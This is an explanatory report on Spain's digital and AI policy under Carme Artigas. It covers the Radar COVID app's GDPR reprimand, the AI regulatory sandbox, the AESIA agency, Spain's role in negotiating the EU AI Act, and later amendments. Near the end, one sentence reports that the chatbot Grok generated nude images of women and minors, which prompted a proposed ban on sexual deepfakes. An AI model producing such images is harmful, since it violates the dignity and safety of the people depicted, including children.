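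### Radar COVID

The court cited Radar COVID, the contact-tracing app that SEDIA developed in 2020, as an example of a public body publishing its source code. Phones with the app exchanged random, short-lived codes over Bluetooth. These codes were not linked to the user's identity or phone. If a user reported a confirmed infection, other phones could check whether they had been close to that person and warn their owners.

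The contact-tracing app's design protected privacy fairly well, but the legal preparation was poor. The March 2020 order behind SEDIA's WhatsApp chatbot had also asked for a self-assessment app and a website. The data protection authority (AEPD) later found that the order did not cover contact tracing, according to its *Recurso de reposición Nº RR/00189/2022*. On 9 June a Health Ministry official sent a letter approving a pilot in the Canary Islands and advising that all the relevant information be sent to the AEPD. On 15 June, the day work on the Charter began, SEDIA's digital administration service agreed to hire the technology company Indra.

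Officials were reviewing the pilot's results by late July, but the two ministries' formal agreement on the app was not published until October (BOE, 2020). The head of the digital administration service signed it on Artigas's behalf.

On 18 February 2022 the AEPD reprimanded SEDIA for breaking several GDPR rules. These concerned:

- lawful, fair and transparent processing, and the ability to demonstrate it
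- the information given to users
- data protection by design
- the contract required when one body processes data for another
- taking decisions that belonged to the body responsible for the data
- the assessment of risks to users

SEDIA appealed to the AEPD to reconsider. Spanish law does not allow the AEPD to fine government departments, so a reprimand was the usual penalty. The list does not include the GDPR's article on data security, and the failings do not mean that the app exposed anyone's identity. But data protection by design was one of the Charter's principles, and the AEPD, an independent authority enforcing binding law, found that SEDIA had fallen short of it while the experts were writing the text.

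### Influence on the EU

The Charter's preamble also states the aim of contributing to the European debate and leading a global move towards "humanist" digitalisation. The Spanish government has since presented the Charter as an influence on the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, which the EU institutions signed in December 2022.

The Charter could have influenced the European declaration on digital rights, which the European Commission proposed in January 2022, six months after Spain adopted the Charter. Both texts are non-binding, put people at the centre and cover AI, children and sustainability. But the Commission had announced plans for a set of digital principles in March 2021, before the Charter was final. Both texts also draw on the same EU law, which could easily explain similar wording.

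A Spanish proposal that changed the declaration's text would be stronger evidence. Without one, it is reasonable to say that Spain contributed to the debate, but not that the Charter shaped the declaration. The declaration also has no section on neurotechnologies, the Charter's most distinctive subject.

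## Artigas on AI risk, and the rules Spain helped to make

Artigas's office was also preparing for the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which, unlike the Charter of Digital Rights, would be binding. Spain offered to test the rules with companies before they took effect, set up an agency to enforce them, and chaired the member states' side of the final negotiations in 2023.

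### What Artigas said about AI, 2020–2023

Artigas's early speeches were mostly about the economy. At an industry conference in September 2020, she called AI a tool for creating jobs and cited a forecast that it would add 11.5% to southern Europe's GDP by 2030, according to Newsbook (2020). She also said AI had to be technically robust, fit "our principles" and operate under rules that made it safe and trustworthy. When the government presented the ENIA that December, she told a forum at the business school Esade that technology should develop "under ethical principles and with guaranteed social rights".

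In June 2021 Artigas's main concern was skills. Davies (2021), in *MWC 2021*, reports that she said 43% of people in Spain lacked digital skills and too few women had technological skills. She also wanted Spain to lead in Spanish-language AI, because most development was in English.

She discussed risk in more detail in an interview with the Spanish edition of MIT Technology Review, probably in the second half of 2021. Del Amo reports in *Spain will be a paradise for 'start-ups'* that Artigas attributed bias to unrepresentative training data and development teams that were not diverse enough. Her remedies included artificial data, a method for auditing algorithms, and research fellowships with half the places for women.

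She was less sure how audits would work. She wanted an independent organisation to carry them out, but said that nobody fully understood some AI mechanisms, which she compared to the brain. She saw little reason to look inside a system if the supplier and customer were both happy and there was no risk of discrimination. That test leaves out other harms to third parties.

Artigas said that "you cannot over-regulate something that has yet to be developed", but that technology could not be left unregulated, like "the Wild West", either. She thought rules could work alongside innovation if the government first tested them with industry, because even a well-written law might demand things that companies could not do.

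OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By June 2023, Artigas was talking mainly about how to comply with the AI Act. Wallace (2023) reports in *Early AI Act compliance would help businesses make adjusting pain-free* that she argued companies should follow the rules voluntarily in the two years before enforcement, which would spare small companies the "painful process" they had gone through with the GDPR.

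Artigas kept the same view of regulation even after her subject changed. In December 2023 she again described its aim as a balance between innovation and rights. The change of subject may have been due as much to Spain's upcoming Council presidency as to ChatGPT.

Bias is the only AI risk that Artigas discussed at length in these statements. She did not mention mass surveillance or manipulation in them, and she treated AI mainly as a source of jobs. On dependence on foreign technology, she said that controlling imported algorithms was "not simple" because of industrial property rights. Her "Wild West" remark was about a lack of rules, not AI escaping human control. She did not address extreme or existential risk in any of the statements, but most were about the economy or a particular law, so the omission is weak evidence of what she thought.

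La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023) reports that Artigas became co-chair of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI in late 2023. The body later made recommendations for international governance, which she discussed in UN News' *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI*.

After leaving office, Artigas gave more weight to democracy. Artigas (2024) argues in a law journal that technology must not sweep away hard-won rights and democratic guarantees. She also credits the Spanish government with coining the term "technological humanism", but this is doubtful because the Esade forum where she spoke in December 2020 already had that name.

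### The regulatory sandbox

In the 2021 interview, Artigas said Spain was close to an agreement with the European Commission's research centre to be the pilot country for the AI Act. She was confident Spain would get the role because "no one else has offered". The Spanish government and the Commission presented the pilot, a regulatory sandbox, in Brussels in June 2022.

The legal basis took more than a year longer. BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (2023) set the rules for the trial. Because the AI Act was not yet final, the decree used the member states' negotiating position of 25 November 2022 as its reference. It also opened the trial to foundation models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out five days after that date.

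The trial was open to companies and public bodies based in Spain or with a permanent establishment there. A group from several countries could apply through a Spanish member. An organisation that only used an AI system could join if the system's provider joined too. Each provider could enter one system, which had to be ready for the market by the end of the trial.

SEDIA would choose among applicants partly by how innovative and explainable their systems were and how well they fitted the Charter of Digital Rights. It would favour start-ups and small companies. The decree excluded military systems, social scoring and most live facial recognition by police.

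Participants would go through four steps:

1. Agree a plan with SEDIA on which requirements to meet.
2. Adapt the system and its documents. The requirements covered risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, transparency, instructions, human oversight, and accuracy and security.
3. Assess their own compliance, submit the evidence and defend it before SEDIA. Anyone who fell short had three months to correct the problems.
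4. Set up a system for monitoring the AI after its release.

A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, might have to check its training data, keep a record of how the software operates and make sure a recruiter could supervise it. The company would also have to report on how the changes affected the gender gap.

Participants were unpaid, and passing had no legal effect outside the trial. They remained liable for harm caused by their own negligence or rule-breaking. Their main benefit was early advice. Everyone else would benefit mainly from the guides, which SEDIA planned to revise with participants' comments and then publish.

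The decree came too late to produce results under Artigas, who left office seven weeks later. It only allowed SEDIA to open a call for applicants. Spain now has 16 published compliance guides, according to Agent Liability, a website for businesses that use AI agents.

### AESIA

The AI Act would require each country to have a supervisory authority, and Spain began setting one up before the law was final. The 2022 budget act authorised the government to prepare a law for the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), and the start-ups act of December 2022 provided for its creation. That month, the cabinet chose A Coruña, in Galicia, as the agency's seat. The following summer, it approved the agency's statute, *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (BOE, 2023). Inside Privacy (2023) described AESIA as the first AI regulator in the EU.

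Under its statute, AESIA advises organisations, trains people, promotes sandboxes, follows trends and runs voluntary certification. It can also inspect AI systems and penalise breaches, but only under the powers that EU and national law give it. The AI Act was not yet in force in 2023, so there were no breaches of it for AESIA to punish. The health ministry, the medicines agency and the labour inspectorate kept their existing powers over AI in their own fields.

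The agency has its own legal personality and budget, and the statute requires its staff to work with "technical independence", but its leadership is much closer to the government. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI automatically chairs the agency, proposes its director and has the casting vote on its governing council. Under the 2023 statute, the council's nine members were the chair, the director, six ministry representatives and one outside expert.

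The official responsible for promoting AI in Spain also leads the body that supervises it, so that body falls short of the independent auditor Artigas called for in 2021. The conflict of interest would be greatest when a public body or a government-funded project broke the rules.

Inside Privacy expected AESIA to start work in December 2023, but the agency did not open until June 2024, after Artigas had left. The AI Act's bans have been enforceable since February 2025. The cabinet did not send Spain's own AI bill to parliament until 26 May 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *Spain makes progress on AI regulation* (2026) reports. The bill names the authorities that will supervise different AI systems, regulates sandboxes and sets the penalties, according to ECIJA's *The Government approves the draft Organic Act on the responsible use* (2026). Congress referred the bill to its economy committee in June.

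### The member states' mandate

The EU's member states adopted their position on the AI Act in late 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. When Spain took over the Council presidency on 1 July 2023, the Council, Parliament and Commission still had to agree a single text in closed talks known as the "trilogue". Spain had promised to protect fundamental rights without undermining innovation, according to Agence Europe's *Future Spanish Presidency of EU Council will focus its work*.

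The country holding the presidency negotiates on behalf of all the member states. Their ambassadors approve its mandate, and it needs a new one to go beyond the old one. Artigas led the Council's team in the final talks (EnSegundos, 2023), so she had to win over the other governments as well as Parliament.

Foundation models were the hardest part of the talks. Parliament and the Spanish presidency wanted a tiered system, with stricter rules for the most powerful models. Bareis (2023), a technology researcher, writes that the talks stalled on 10 November when France, Germany and Italy rejected this. Eight days later the three countries proposed a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

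They worried mainly that the rules would hold back European start-ups such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, as Fortune (2023) reported. The rules also faced an objection of principle, that the AI Act was meant to regulate risky uses of AI and a foundation model has no single use. The case for rules was that a company building on someone else's model often cannot see how its maker trained or tested it. If the maker has no duties, the smaller company has to manage risks it cannot check. Amnesty International warned that the three governments were putting the whole law at risk.

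The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December. On 5 December Artigas told a meeting of EU ministers, "We have aligned our positions and we have enough flexibility", as quoted in Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023). She admitted that some positions were still far from Parliament's, according to Table.Media's *Trilogue on the AI Act* (2023).

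### The deal of 8–9 December

The final talks began on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators worked for 22 hours, broke off on Thursday and resumed on Friday morning. They reached a deal shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks.

They had settled the rules for general-purpose models in the first session. Agence Europe describes two tiers:

| | All general-purpose models | Models with "systemic risk" |
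|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any, with exemptions for many open-source models | Those above a threshold of computing used in training |
| Duties | Technical documentation, compliance with copyright law, a summary of the training content | The same, plus model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and reports on serious incidents and energy use |

The threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs in training. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of pieces of text in training. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion pieces of text would need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion pieces, it would need 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, putting it in the stricter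 tier.

Computing power is easy to measure and gives companies a clear threshold. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because developers can make a smaller model more capable with better data or methods.

Friday's session covered bans and policing. Parliament had wanted a full ban on live facial recognition in public places. Under the deal, police can use it in certain cases, such as to prevent a terrorist attack or to find victims or suspects of listed serious crimes. They need prior authorisation and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. These exceptions resemble those in the Spanish sandbox decree.

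Each side gained on different issues:

| Issue | Outcome | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Binding rules, with codes to help companies comply | Parliament |
| Live facial recognition by police | Allowed in listed cases | Member states |
| High-risk police tools that have not passed the required checks | Allowed in emergencies | Member states |
| Military AI | Allowed, including through contractors | Member states |
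| Face databases built by mass collection of images | Banned | Parliament |
| Emotion recognition | Banned at work and in education | Parliament, in part |

France, Germany and Italy gave up the most on models, although the law kept the codes they wanted as a supplement. The result was close to the presidency's tiered proposal. Companies that used banned AI could face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists a right for consumers to complain and receive meaningful explanations, giving legal force to something the Charter had only described.

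### Objections to the deal

Rights groups objected mainly to the police exceptions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished Chan's (2023) news report, *EU agrees on landmark artificial intelligence rules*, under a headline about "serious loopholes". Live facial recognition has to scan everyone who walks past to find one suspect, so even a narrow exception requires cameras and software that could monitor a whole crowd. Supporters of the exceptions could point to the need for authorisation and the seriousness of the crimes.

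Artigas did not answer this objection directly in her statement on the deal. She said negotiators had kept "an extremely delicate balance", promoting innovation "whilst fully respecting the fundamental rights of our citizens", as Lokmat Times' *European Council and Parliament strike deal on first rules for AI* reported. This claim is hard to reconcile with the deal's weaker protection against live facial recognition, on which Parliament gave way.

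Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, criticised the cost of the deal. Today in the Markets quoted her as saying that companies would spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers. She also said that the late rules on foundation models had overturned the principle of regulating uses rather than technology.

Artigas replied that France and Germany supported the text, according to The Irish Times' *EU agrees 'historic' deal with world's first laws to regulate AI* (2023). The ambassadors' unanimous approval in February 2024 supports her claim and shows that the governments could accept the compromise, but it doesn't show that compliance would be cheap. Her earlier advice to start complying voluntarily was a more practical answer for small companies, although it would only spread the work over a longer period.

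### What has happened to the AI Act since

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed that August. The rules for high-risk systems, which make up most of the law, were due to apply from August 2026.

Before that date, the EU postponed them. Negotiators agreed an amendment on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk uses such as hiring and education now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The requirements that Spain designed its sandbox to test in 2023 therefore do not yet bind companies.

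The same amendment made another part of the law stricter. In January 2026 Spain proposed a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes, after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced nude images of women and minors. France backed the proposal, and negotiators included it in the May agreement, according to La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026). The ban applies from 2 December 2026.
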